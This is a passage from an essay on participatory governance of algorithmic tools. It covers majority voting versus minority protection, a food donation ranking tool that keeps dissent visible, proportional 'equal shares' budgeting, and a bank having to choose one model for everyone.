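A majority can outvote the people with the most to lose even when everyone is well informed. Team 3 agreed that its subgroup checks must include at least age and gender, but it did not require foreign-worker status, the third attribute in the tool. A foreign applicant might have thought that attribute the most important.

Luo and colleagues reply that tools should display each person's preferences and reasons, so that a group can see a minority view before it votes. For larger groups, they suggest electing or appointing representatives. The food donation tool shows each group's ranking beside the total, so dissent remains visible after the vote. A dispatcher can see when recipient organisations dislike the top recommendation, but she does not have to act on this. One staff member said she might use the rankings to break ties.

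Proportional voting lets minorities decide part of the outcome. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for communities to decide together which projects to fund. In the basic version, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and a project gets money if its supporters can jointly afford it. If 30 of 100 voters want a project that costs 30% of the budget, the other 70 can't block it. Afterwards, participants get a receipt showing how their share was spent.

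This could suit food donations, because there are many of them and each group's preferences could decide some. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) instead proposes Borda voting among AI models that different people contribute, but has not put it into practice. Neither approach solves the problem of a bank that must choose one model for everyone. The bank cannot give the 20 people from the refused postcode control of a fifth of the model, so they need either a rule that protects them whatever the majority thinks or a right to challenge the model's decisions.
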